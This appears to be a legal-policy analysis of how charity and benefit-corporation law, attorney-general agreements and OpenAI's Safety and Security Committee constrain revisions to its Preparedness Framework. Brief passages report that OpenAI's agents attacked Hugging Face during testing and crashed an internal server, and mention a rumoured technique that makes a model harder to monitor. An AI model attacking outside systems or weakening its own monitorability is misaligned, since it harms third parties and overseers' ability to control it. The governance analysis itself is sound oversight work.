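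The Knapp Foundation in New York followed every formal step for an amendment and still lost. Joseph Knapp set it up in 1923 to help employees of his printing and publishing companies, and their families. By the 1980s almost nobody was applying. The trustees wanted to dissolve the foundation and give its assets to a second Knapp foundation, in North Carolina, which had the same trustees and was exempt from federal tax but didn't help individuals. In January 1983 they amended the certificate to allow the transfer. The attorney general did not object, a judge approved the amendment, and the trustees moved $700,000, leaving $211,000 in the New York foundation.

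A company that claimed to be a successor to one of Knapp's businesses sued, along with two of its employees. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp* (1985), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals held that the approval had been a formality. Nobody had asked whether the circumstances justified using money given for one purpose for another, a question for a judge applying something close to cy pres. The majority thought that letting trustees avoid that question by rewriting the certificate would "shortcircuit completely" the limits in the rest of the statute. It did not decide whether the trustees' plan should pass the proper review.

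Judge Jasen dissented. The statute allowed a nonprofit to change its purposes "without limitation", and he thought the majority had made that power worthless. He also thought the majority had been paternalistic towards trustees whom nobody accused of bad faith. He cited a law review note arguing that an amendment is a legitimate alternative to cy pres, even where the terms of a gift come from "a donor living in a different age".

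The dissent has a point about outdated purposes, and the Knapp Foundation was a good example of one. But the majority's rule still allowed the foundation's money to go to someone other than the printers, as long as a judge looked at the facts first. That seems a reasonable requirement, since trustees could otherwise accept gifts for one purpose and vote the next day to spend them on another.

### Why old money may stay with the old purpose

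Both judgments support a distinction between a corporation's future activities and its existing property. An amendment changes what the corporation may do from then on, and later donors can read the new clause before they give, whereas earlier donors could read only the old one. Suppose a charity holds $80 million when it changes its purpose and then receives $20 million in unrestricted gifts. On this reasoning, it could spend the $20 million on the new purpose at once but would need a court's permission to use the $80 million for it.

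Gifts that arrive long after a charity changes its purpose may also have been written with the old purpose in mind. Child's Hospital in Albany stopped running a hospital in June 1999 and amended its certificate to support the local Episcopal diocese. In the New York case *Matter of Hummel*, the bank managing two family trusts had to ask a court who should receive the money due to go to "Child's Hospital".

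The petitioners make the same argument about OpenAI, saying that it could not lawfully use donations received before the open-source amendment, or the products it built with them, for the amended purpose. The 2015 certificate supports this argument because it made OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE", the article that contained the open-source commitment. This resembles the promise in the Hahnemann bylaws but is weaker, because it doesn't rule out amending Article Three. OpenAI could argue that the property is dedicated to whatever purposes the article contains at the time.

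OpenAI responded differently to the petition, saying that nothing had been diverted. It said that the charity had transferred assets to its subsidiary in 2019 for fair value, based on an independent valuation, and that its charitable assets were now mainly its equity stakes. That addresses the charge that OpenAI gave the assets away too cheaply, but not which purpose governs the equity, because property that a charity receives in exchange for dedicated assets would normally be dedicated to the same purpose.

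The open-source dispute may not be worth winning, because OpenAI had only promised to "seek" to open-source its technology "when applicable". A court could find that it had kept such a loose promise even while publishing very little. The principle would matter much more if the OpenAI Foundation replaced its mission of benefiting all of humanity with a narrower one. Critics could then argue that the shares it already held in OpenAI Group must still serve the old mission, whatever the new clause allowed.

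A Delaware court might reach a different result, because *Alco Gravure* relied on New York statutes that expressly limit how charities use gifts, and Delaware's section 242 does not address assets that a charity already holds. The *Oberly* duty to protect a charity's property for its purpose supports the same result as *Alco Gravure*, but does not establish it without further argument.

### When a purpose has failed

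Cy pres applies when a charity can no longer sensibly do what a gift requires. In a New York case about gifts to a foundation that supported St. Clare's Hospital, summarised by the New York Appellate Digest (2013), the court had to find that changed circumstances made it "impracticable or impossible" to follow the terms strictly. It also had to find a general charitable intent, meaning that the donors wanted to do a certain kind of good, not only to support one institution. The donors' other charitable gifts helped prove this. Many states also allow cy pres if the purpose has become unlawful or would be wasteful to carry out, as when a fund is far larger than its purpose could ever require.

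The charity, or whoever holds the money, applies to a court and notifies the attorney general, who can support the application, oppose it or propose another use. The parties sometimes settle, but a judge still has to approve the terms. In *Matter of Board of Trustees of Huntington Free Lib. & Reading Room*, a New York trial judge refused to approve a settlement between a library's trustees and the attorney general. An appeal court reversed that decision, over a dissent that stressed that cy pres always involves "a large measure of discretion".

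A developer is very unlikely to need cy pres to loosen its safety framework. It would have to claim that its purpose had failed, and directors who weaken a safeguard nearly always claim that they are still pursuing the purpose. Showing that safety had become expensive or that a rival was ahead would not be enough, because those facts make it harder, but not impossible, to ensure that AI benefits humanity. On some views, they make the charity's work more important.

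OpenAI's purpose could also fail if advanced AI turned out to be unachievable, or if another developer built it safely and shared the benefits so widely that nothing was left to ensure. The Foundation might then have large assets and no remaining task, and a court could direct the money to a similar purpose, perhaps reducing the dangers of another technology. That decision would have little to do with how carefully OpenAI had tested its models.

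### Changing the terms and keeping the purpose

Deviation is a more limited power. A court uses it only when circumstances the donor did not foresee have made a term of the gift an obstacle.

The best-known American example is the Barnes Foundation, an educational charity with a famous collection of Impressionist and modern paintings. Albert Barnes, who founded it in 1922, required the paintings to stay where he had hung them, in a gallery in Merion, outside Philadelphia. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money, and it asked a Pennsylvania court to let it enlarge its board and move the collection into the city, where more people would visit. Large donors had promised to help. Some of the foundation's students objected. In December 2004, after two rounds of hearings, the judge allowed the move. He accepted that the foundation couldn't raise enough by less drastic means, such as selling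 other property, and that the location was a term of the gift, not its purpose. The new gallery, which opened in 2012, reproduces Barnes's arrangement of the paintings.

The attorney general's office supported the move before the hearings began, and the judge criticised it for helping the foundation's lawyers instead of testing their evidence. In any proceeding where the attorney general is the public's main representative, an attorney general who agrees too readily can leave the court with nobody to argue the other side properly.

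Many people who loved the old gallery thought its location was part of what Barnes was trying to teach, so the line between a term and a purpose was as open to dispute there as it is with safety frameworks. But the foundation had to go to court only because Barnes had imposed the restriction. If its own directors had decided in 1990 to keep the pictures in Merion, later directors could have reversed the decision at an ordinary meeting.

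### Trust rules and a charity's general assets

Cy pres and deviation developed for trusts, in which a trustee holds property under someone else's instructions. A charitable corporation owns its property, so courts have had to decide how far trust rules apply to it. In a 1939 decision that *Alco Gravure* quotes, a New York court said that a charitable corporation isn't subject to all the rules for trustees, but it can't accept a gift for one purpose and use it for another unless a court applying cy pres allows it.

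When a gift has specific conditions, the result is close to the one under trust law. If someone gives a university $5 million for cancer research, the directors can't spend it on a stadium, even though both are within the university's purposes. If the gift has no conditions, they can spend it on anything within the charity's purposes and change their plans for it as often as they like.

California applies trust language to nearly everything a charity owns. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes a 1953 decision under which a charity, by accepting assets, creates a trust for its "declared corporate purposes", as though a donor had expressly limited their use. On this view, income from sales and investments is held for the charity's purpose just as donations are. OpenAI objected that the case involved a society accused of passing assets to its own members when it dissolved. That describes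 the facts fairly but doesn't show that the principle is wrong. Delaware reaches a similar result through the *Oberly* duty.

Even California's broad rule ties a charity's assets only to its purpose and doesn't turn every internal policy into a term of a trust. A charity with general assets may change its accounting rules, hiring policy or laboratory procedures without asking a judge. In principle, it may change a safety framework in the same way, unless the revision is one of the rare ones that abandon the purpose itself.

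### Whether a court would ever need to vary a safety framework

Revising a safety framework would not normally call for deviation, a court's power to vary a term. That power is useful when the directors can't vary the term themselves, but a framework is a rule that the charity's own management made and can change. If OpenAI applied for permission to raise a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, a judge would probably ask why it needed the court's permission. Directors also can't claim a court's authority for a doubtful revision simply by calling it a deviation.

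An outsider can change that by paying for the safeguard. Suppose a donor gives a developer $10 million "for testing models against the biological thresholds published in December 2023". The developer could still revise those thresholds for its own decisions, but it couldn't spend the $10 million on something else. Under New York's statute, as the New York Court of Appeals described it, the developer would first ask the donor for written consent to lift the restriction. If the donor had died or was unavailable, the developer could apply to a court, with notice to the attorney general, and the judge could lift the restriction if they found it "obsolete, inappropriate, or impracticable". Restrictions tied to old tests for dangerous capabilities would often qualify, because newer models exceed what those tests can measure.

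A charity might also bind itself by a promise to donors in general, as Hahnemann did in its bylaws. If a developer raised money with a pledge never to weaken its framework, donors could argue that their gifts came with that term. OpenAI's framework would be poor evidence of such a pledge, since OpenAI always expected to amend it.

The attorney general in *Hahnemann* made the broader argument that directors breach their duty to people who gave without conditions if they abandon the work the charity had presented to the public as its own. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found it unnecessary to decide this. *Queen of Angels* gives the argument some support in California, but that case concerned a charity abandoning its work, and most changes to a threshold would fall well short of that.

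### Writing the framework into the certificate

The directors would have less freedom if the framework's main commitments were in the certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages a corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the certificate. A term in the certificate would therefore limit the board's power to manage, whereas a policy is one way the board uses that power. The chief executive could no longer approve a change alone, and a decision to release a model in breach of the term could be challenged as ultra vires.

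In Delaware, however, the same board could delete the commitment by amending the certificate. If the board has nine directors and five make a quorum, three votes at a meeting of five would ordinarily be enough to change a policy. An amendment would need five votes, because the statute requires a majority of all the directors, not only of those who attend. The amendment would be somewhat harder to pass, and filing it would leave a public record, but the charity still wouldn't have to warn the attorney general.

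Section 242 allows a charity to make its certificate harder to amend. The certificate can require more than a majority, such as seven of nine directors, and a smaller number can't then remove that requirement. It can also require the consent of a particular class of members. A developer could create a membership class of independent scientists with a veto over amendments, including any that would abolish the veto. This would protect a safety commitment far better than the purpose clause alone.

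A commitment would also have more protection in the certificate's purpose clause than in an article about board procedure, because New York requires approval for changes to a charity's purposes and powers. The purpose clause is also where a donor would look. If the charity later removed the commitment, *Alco Gravure* suggests that money received while the commitment was in force might remain subject to it, and the directors would need a court to release those funds even after a valid amendment.

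These protections also make a mistaken commitment hard to change. The Barnes Foundation waited more than two years for permission to move its paintings. If OpenAI's 2023 scoring method had been written into its certificate and protected by a veto, a disagreement with the scientists could have forced OpenAI to keep using the method or ask a court for relief while new models awaited a decision.

A general commitment in the certificate would go out of date more slowly than a threshold. The certificate might require the charity to test every frontier model for catastrophic dangers before release and have people outside the company check the results, while leaving the methods and danger levels to the framework. Directors could then revise the framework as often as the science required, but they couldn't end the testing or the outside checks without amending the certificate.

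## What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

OpenAI has promised to give attorneys general more warning of some changes than Delaware's amendment statute requires. It made these promises during its October 2025 restructuring, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. California's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI (the California memorandum), and Delaware's issued a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) with nearly the same conditions.

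The California memorandum never mentions the Preparedness Framework. Its closest reference is to "applicable risk thresholds". OpenAI can therefore loosen the framework without notifying California under the memorandum, unless the revision also changes something the memorandum covers.

### The events that require notice or approval

| Paragraph | What it requires | When | Does a revised framework trigger it? |
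| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter | Continuing | No |
| 7 | The Foundation approves changes to OpenAI Group's mission article or governance guidelines, and four other kinds of action | Beforehand, in writing | Only if those documents change too |
| 9 | OpenAI sends the attorney general the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and any material amendments | "Promptly" | Only if the contract changes too |
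| 11 | The Foundation tells the attorney general about material changes to the committee's authority | In advance | Only if the revision changes that authority |
| 17 | OpenAI Group publishes a report on its progress towards the mission | At least annually | No, though the report could discuss it |
| 18 | Foundation directors and company executives make themselves available to meet the attorney general | Twice a year for directors, quarterly for executives | No, though he could ask about it |
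| 19 | The Foundation notifies the attorney general of changes to the company's control, mission, special shares or headquarters | 21 days before it consents | No |

Paragraph 19 is the strictest of these. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Foundation's special Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. But he has no veto under this paragraph, so to stop a proposal he must persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

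The 21-day notice requirement covers a change to the mission "as set out in the PBC Delaware charter", and "charter" there means OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Drastically weakening the framework would leave the certificate unchanged, so it would not require this notice, even though a critic might argue that it changes the mission in practice.

The 21-day list also omits the Foundation's own purpose clause, so paragraph 19 wouldn't by its terms require advance notice if the Foundation amended that clause in its certificate. Paragraph 3 requires the two missions to be identical, so OpenAI Group would have to amend its certificate to match, and that amendment would require notice. This probably works, but it is a roundabout way to protect the charitable purpose that the attorney general is responsible for supervising.

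Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its "Corporate Governance Guidelines". Such guidelines usually cover how a board works, including its committees and the independence of its directors. If OpenAI put its main safety commitments there, it couldn't loosen them without the Foundation's approval. It still wouldn't have to tell the attorney general about the change, because the guidelines aren't on the 21-day list.

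It would also be hard to argue that OpenAI made an unwritten promise to keep its framework as strict as it was in October 2025. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains "all the terms and conditions agreed upon by the Parties". The attorney general relied on the accuracy of documents OpenAI had given him, which may have included the framework, but a company can describe a policy accurately and still revise it a year later.

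The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the concessions ensure that "safety will be prioritized". They do this mainly by specifying who makes safety decisions and what those people may consider, while OpenAI still controls the framework's contents. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a 21-day wait before every revision would delay changes that strengthen the framework as well as those that weaken it. OpenAI needed to tighten its rules quickly after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

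A narrower duty would have avoided most of that problem. OpenAI could have agreed to give notice only of revisions that would let it train or release a model when the previous version would have prevented it from doing so. OpenAI would have had to judge which revisions qualified, but it already has to judge which changes to the committee's authority are "material".

### The Delaware statement

The Delaware Department of Justice described its notice condition more loosely when it announced the terms, saying that its attorney general would receive "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". Taken alone, that phrase might cover a major rewrite of the framework, particularly one that changed who approves a release.

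Not For Private Gain (2026) has a table that compares the two states' conditions paragraph by paragraph. It lists the same 21-day notice period for Delaware as for California, and the same events, except for moving the headquarters. It lists no condition in either state about revising the framework. So Delaware probably doesn't add a requirement to report revisions that California lacks, and the announcement's broad phrase is best read as a summary of narrower duties.

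### Whether the committee must approve a revision

The Safety and Security Committee has more say over the framework than either attorney general. It oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" of the whole enterprise, and the California memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. A rule about which dangers will stop a release is a safety practice, so on a natural reading the committee can block a looser framework.

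OpenAI could defend a narrower reading, under which the committee may examine a revision and perhaps undo it, but the company needn't get its approval first. The approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and management approved revisions to the framework before the restructuring, while the board could reverse them.

The answer is probably in two documents that OpenAI has not published: the contract and a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's powers. California's attorney general is entitled to the contract, so he should be able to find out whether a revision needs the committee's approval, but the public can't. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract.

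Under paragraph 11, the Foundation would have to give the attorney general advance notice of a revision that reduced the committee's authority. One example is a new version of the framework that let the committee review only models that reach the Critical threshold, which would keep it from reviewing most releases.

Suppose the new version leaves the committee's powers alone but no longer requires staff to send it test results for models below Critical. The committee could still halt any release, but it would often have no way to know that it should. OpenAI could say the committee's authority hadn't changed, and the literal wording would support it.

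Paragraph 10 partly addresses this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and must receive the information that its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are told about safety. This doesn't help if staff tell neither board, and in 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise to give its board a monthly safety report.

### What the power to halt a release can replace

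A developer can defend a looser threshold by arguing that the committee can still halt the release of any model it thinks is dangerous, even one that the thresholds would let through. That is correct as a statement of the committee's legal powers.

Loosening the threshold changes what happens if the committee does nothing. The stricter threshold bars the company from releasing a dangerous model until it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. If the threshold is loosened, the company can release the same model unless the committee steps in.

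Suppose OpenAI prepares 12 models for release in a year. Under the old threshold, it would have had to hold back five until their safeguards were good enough. Under the new one, it has to hold back two. The committee has the same power over all 12 as before, but it now has to spot the danger in three more models itself, possibly without the safeguards analysis that the old rule would have required staff to write.

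The committee's power to halt a release is also a poor substitute for limits on development. Paragraph 11 names halting a release as the most severe measure and doesn't mention halting training. The committee might be able to halt training under its right to approve safety practices in "model development and deployment", but this is less certain. If OpenAI raised its Critical threshold, it could keep training a model that it would have had to stop training under the old one, and the committee's clearest power wouldn't apply until someone proposed to release the model.

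### How the committee has used its power

In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee's record at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that the company had not pushed back.

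Kolter's account of two formal delays is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company submits. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The delays are such evidence, though Kolter was describing his own committee's work.

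The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both delays may predate the California memorandum. Paragraph 11 addresses releases that OpenAI's thresholds would permit, but it is unclear whether they would have permitted these. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

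Even less is known about what the committee did before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

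### Whether the committee has the staff and independence it needs

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the Foundation oversees the company. His description is still odd, because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

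Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. It doesn't mention the committee, so *OpenAI Report Card*, a watchdog's assessment one year after the restructuring, goes too far in claiming that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's directors would therefore have trouble blaming OpenAI Group if the committee were understaffed.

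The watchdog also reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. The memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to give notice of that either. Losing the team could matter more than a changed threshold, because a committee without its own staff presumably relies on the company's experts.

The two boards still overlap almost completely. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, and he and Kolter are now the only two of its 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the minimum requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

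The California memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so he may not qualify. But "current" could also mean in office at the deadline, and Delaware's announcement simply requires two directors who serve only on that board. The complaint would be technical anyway, because a new director who knows the subject may well improve oversight more than an existing one who gives up a seat on the company's board.

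The Foundation holds shares in the company and a warrant that entitles it to more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In 2025, Not for Private Gain worried that the warrant could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Committee members may consider only the mission when they decide on safety, so they couldn't openly rely on the warrant. But outsiders can't check whether it influences them, because the committee's reasons aren't public. The campaign wanted the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time, of how the committee reached each important decision.

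OpenAI can partly answer the complaint that part-time directors lack technical expertise, because it is letting four outside organisations examine its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, sets out rules for these assessors on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They could supply much of the missing expertise if their findings reach the committee before it has to decide.

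### The status of the OpenAI Charter

Paragraph 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not for Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got".

The California memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to give notice before it edits the Charter. If the company deleted its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI, the attorney general could object that OpenAI was no longer publishing the document it had agreed to publish. OpenAI might reply that the memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't prohibit changes to its wording. The attorney general would have the better argument, because OpenAI would have conceded little by agreeing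 to publish whatever was at that address.

Most revisions of the framework wouldn't affect the Charter. Its principles concern broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation, and don't specify how dangerous a model must be before OpenAI stops. Even the framework's clause on competitors is compatible with the Charter's promise about a rival that takes safety seriously, since the clause concerns rivals with weaker safeguards. But a new rule that OpenAI would never slow down for any competitor would contradict the Charter, and an attorney general could then cite paragraph 4.

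The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had given little indication of how it now regarded that promise. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guided its work, beginning with democratization, and linked to a page that set them out. The company can have two sets of principles, but having both makes it harder to tell which one it uses to carry out its mission.

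### Regular meetings

The meetings under paragraph 18 are the easiest way for California to learn the reasons for a revision. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter, or more often as needed. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The attorney general could put a new version of the framework on the agenda and ask what the committee thought of it.

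The attorney general might ask about a revision to the safety framework too late. If OpenAI adopted one the day after a quarterly meeting, it could release several models under the new rules before the next meeting. He can ask for an earlier meeting, but he would first have to know about the revision.

Neither side has published what they discuss at their meetings, but their dispute over the Hugging Face attack suggests that the meetings have limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November against both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "just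 a smattering of publicly available information", and that it broke its internal policies.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published about the attack. No court has tested the allegations, and an attorney general preparing a lawsuit might want a subpoena even after helpful meetings. But if the attorney general is right about how OpenAI answered his subpoenas, he can hardly count on the company to volunteer its reasons for loosening a threshold.

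### The annual report on the mission

At least once a year, OpenAI Group must publish a report that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. Delaware benefit corporations don't ordinarily have to report publicly on their public benefit. Not For Private Gain found no such report from OpenAI in September 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by mid-November. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, so the first report looks late if the year runs from that date. But the California memorandum doesn't set a date, and OpenAI could argue that a report published by the end of December 2026 would be on time.

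When the report appears, it may not mention the framework. The memorandum doesn't specify any topics for it, and according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, a benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to report. OpenAI could even present faster releases as progress on safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

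Not For Private Gain lists eight topics for the report to cover, including how the committee has used its authority, what staff and money it has, and how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Surprisingly, revisions to the Preparedness Framework are not a separate item, even though the paper criticises the framework at length. OpenAI could add a short table showing each rule it loosened during the year, the reason, and whether the committee approved the change before it took effect.

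## How a benefit corporation changes its public benefit, compared with a nonprofit

OpenAI has to provide these reports and notices because a charity controls it. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) that isn't controlled by a charity can replace its stated public benefit if its directors and stockholders approve the change. Delaware's PBC statute doesn't require the company to tell an attorney general.

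That statute, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, treats a PBC as a for-profit company that follows the general corporation law except where the statute adds to it. Section 362 requires the certificate of incorporation to identify "one or more specific public benefits" in its statement of purpose. A public benefit can be a good effect, or a reduction in a bad effect, on people or communities other than the stockholders. A developer could therefore name a narrow benefit, such as reducing the chance that AI helps someone build a biological weapon.

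OpenAI Group and Anthropic both chose benefits so broad that they will rarely need to amend them.

### The vote to amend

A PBC amends its benefit under section 242, the same section that nonprofits use, but if the company has stockholders, they must approve the change as well as the board. Once the board has approved the new wording, it needs the approval of holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Unvoted shares count against the amendment, so if a company has 100 million voting shares and only 70 million are voted, 45 million votes in favour are still too few.

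Until 2020, Delaware required approval by two-thirds of the voting stock to change or delete a public benefit. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 363 was titled "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights". Appraisal rights let a stockholder who objects to a change have a court value the shares and make the company pay for them. By the time of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the legislature had removed the two-thirds requirement and replaced that section with one about nonprofits.

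The repeal made the form easier to enter and to leave. An ordinary company becomes a PBC by amending its certificate under section 242, according to a casebook from H2O, and a PBC can now become an ordinary company again by the same vote. A reasonable argument for the change is that investors may be more willing to let a company adopt a public benefit if they know it can drop one that turns out badly. But the repeal also raised the share of stock needed to keep the benefit from just over a third to half.

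Many other states base their laws on a model act promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies socially responsible businesses. The model act requires two-thirds of the votes of every class of shares, including classes that normally can't vote, to add, change or delete a specific public benefit. The disadvantage of this rule is that a small class of shareholders can block even sensible changes. The act also gives every benefit corporation a general purpose of benefiting society and the environment, which remains in place when the specific benefit changes.

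In Delaware, a PBC's purpose is formally harder to amend than a nonprofit's. The change requires only a simple majority vote of stockholders, but a nonprofit's board can usually act alone. Stockholders are still an odd choice to protect a public benefit, because it exists partly to limit how far directors pursue the stockholders' financial interests.

### What happens to the money

Cy pres doesn't apply to a PBC's own assets, since nobody has dedicated them to charity. If a PBC with $80 million amends its public benefit, it can immediately spend all of that money on the new one. A charity that changed its purpose might need a court's permission to spend money it had collected under the old purpose on the new one.

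A PBC that amends its public benefit is still bound by the conditions on money it has received, such as a foundation's grant agreement for testing biological risks. A charity that owns shares in a PBC must also keep using those shares for the charity's own purpose, however the PBC amends its certificate.

The current section 363 of the Delaware Code also bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC. Without that rule, a charity's assets could pass in one transaction to a company whose stockholders could later change its purpose. The rule doesn't prevent a charity from owning a PBC, which is the arrangement OpenAI adopted.

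### Whether a safety framework is a standard under section 366

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least once every two years. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The directors can set and change the objectives and standards without a stockholder vote.

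A safety framework only partly fits that description. Most of its rules specify what staff should do when a model turns out to be dangerous, and don't measure progress. But its tests and thresholds could serve as standards. If the board's objective was to release no model with an unprotected cyberattack capability, the tests would provide evidence of whether the company had met it.

Who adopted the framework also matters, because section 366 refers to standards that "the board of directors has adopted". OpenAI's chief executive can approve a new Preparedness Framework, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI Group's board had adopted it too. Anthropic's earlier policies fit the wording better because they required board approval.

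Showing that the framework is a standard would do little for someone who objects to weakening it, because the board may replace a standard and report the change later. Suppose a company sends out its statement in January 2027 and loosens its framework in February. Its next statement isn't due until January 2029, and section 366 doesn't require it to compare the new standards with the old ones. The company could therefore report that it fully met its standards without saying that it had lowered them. A stockholder who compared the two statements might notice, but the statute doesn't entitle anyone else to a copy.

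Section 366 lets a company's certificate or bylaws require more frequent statements, publication of those statements, or the use of a third party's standard. A third party's standard would restrain the directors most, because they couldn't rewrite it. They might still be able to drop the requirement to use it if that requirement was only in the bylaws, which many boards can amend.

### OpenAI Group's mission-only rule

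Before its restructuring, OpenAI's for-profit company had to put the mission first in every decision. Its operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". By default, however, directors of a PBC only have to balance the public benefit against other interests. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI would lose the duty to put its mission first unless it wrote that duty into the new company's certificate.

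Giving the nonprofit power over the board would not have solved this problem. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete written while the plan was under review, points out that the power to fire directors doesn't change their legal duties while they are in office. A director could have properly balanced profit against the mission and been fired for it.

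The two attorneys general obtained a narrower version of the old duty. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, they may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", so they must also disregard a partner's launch plans or the staff's bonuses, except where these affect the mission.

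Revising a safety framework seems to be this kind of issue, because the framework determines when a danger stops OpenAI from training or releasing a model. If the directors loosened it to win contracts or to raise the share price before a stock offering, they would breach the certificate without amending it, because they would be relying on something it requires them to ignore.

The mission-only rule is in one respect stricter than the charity law that governs the OpenAI Foundation. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a critic has to identify a palpable threat to the charitable purpose. A critic relying on the mission-only rule has to prove what the directors considered, and a revision of the safety framework could be a breach even if it proved harmless. But directors who adopted a dangerous revision because they sincerely thought it would help humanity would have obeyed this rule.

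Evidence of a breach therefore has to concern the directors' reasons. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, largely because of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that OpenAI's controls were weak, but it does little to show that the directors were thinking about stockholders, since they may have misjudged the risk or never heard about it.

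The same assessment mentions a rumour that Astra uses a technique making the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If true, this would be more relevant, because accepting less monitoring in return for lower costs would be a safety decision with a financial benefit. The board's papers might show whether the savings were a reason for the decision. But the technique could also benefit the mission, and the decision may never have reached the board.

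### Who has to follow the rule

The memorandum describes the rule as binding OpenAI Group's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't mention other executives. The chief executive can approve a revised framework, and the board only needs a chance to reverse it, so OpenAI could argue that a revision made by management isn't a board decision.

This would be a bad reading of the rule. Executives get their authority from the board, and it would be strange if the board could avoid a limit on its own reasoning by delegating the decision. Sam Altman is also a director, so he could hardly ignore the limit when acting as chief executive. The reading is still arguable because the rule concerns what directors consider, and directors who never saw a revision did not consider anything about it. The simplest remedy would be for the board to vote on every revision that lets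 OpenAI train or release a model that the previous version would have blocked.

### What counts as a safety issue

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it understands "safety and security". The memorandum includes under that term all decisions that the committee's members make in that role, and Not for Private Gain treated this in 2025 as part of the definition. This helps when the committee reviews a revised framework, because its decision then falls under the term. But management could call a revision administrative, never send it to the committee, and then cite the lack of committee review as evidence that no safety issue was involved.

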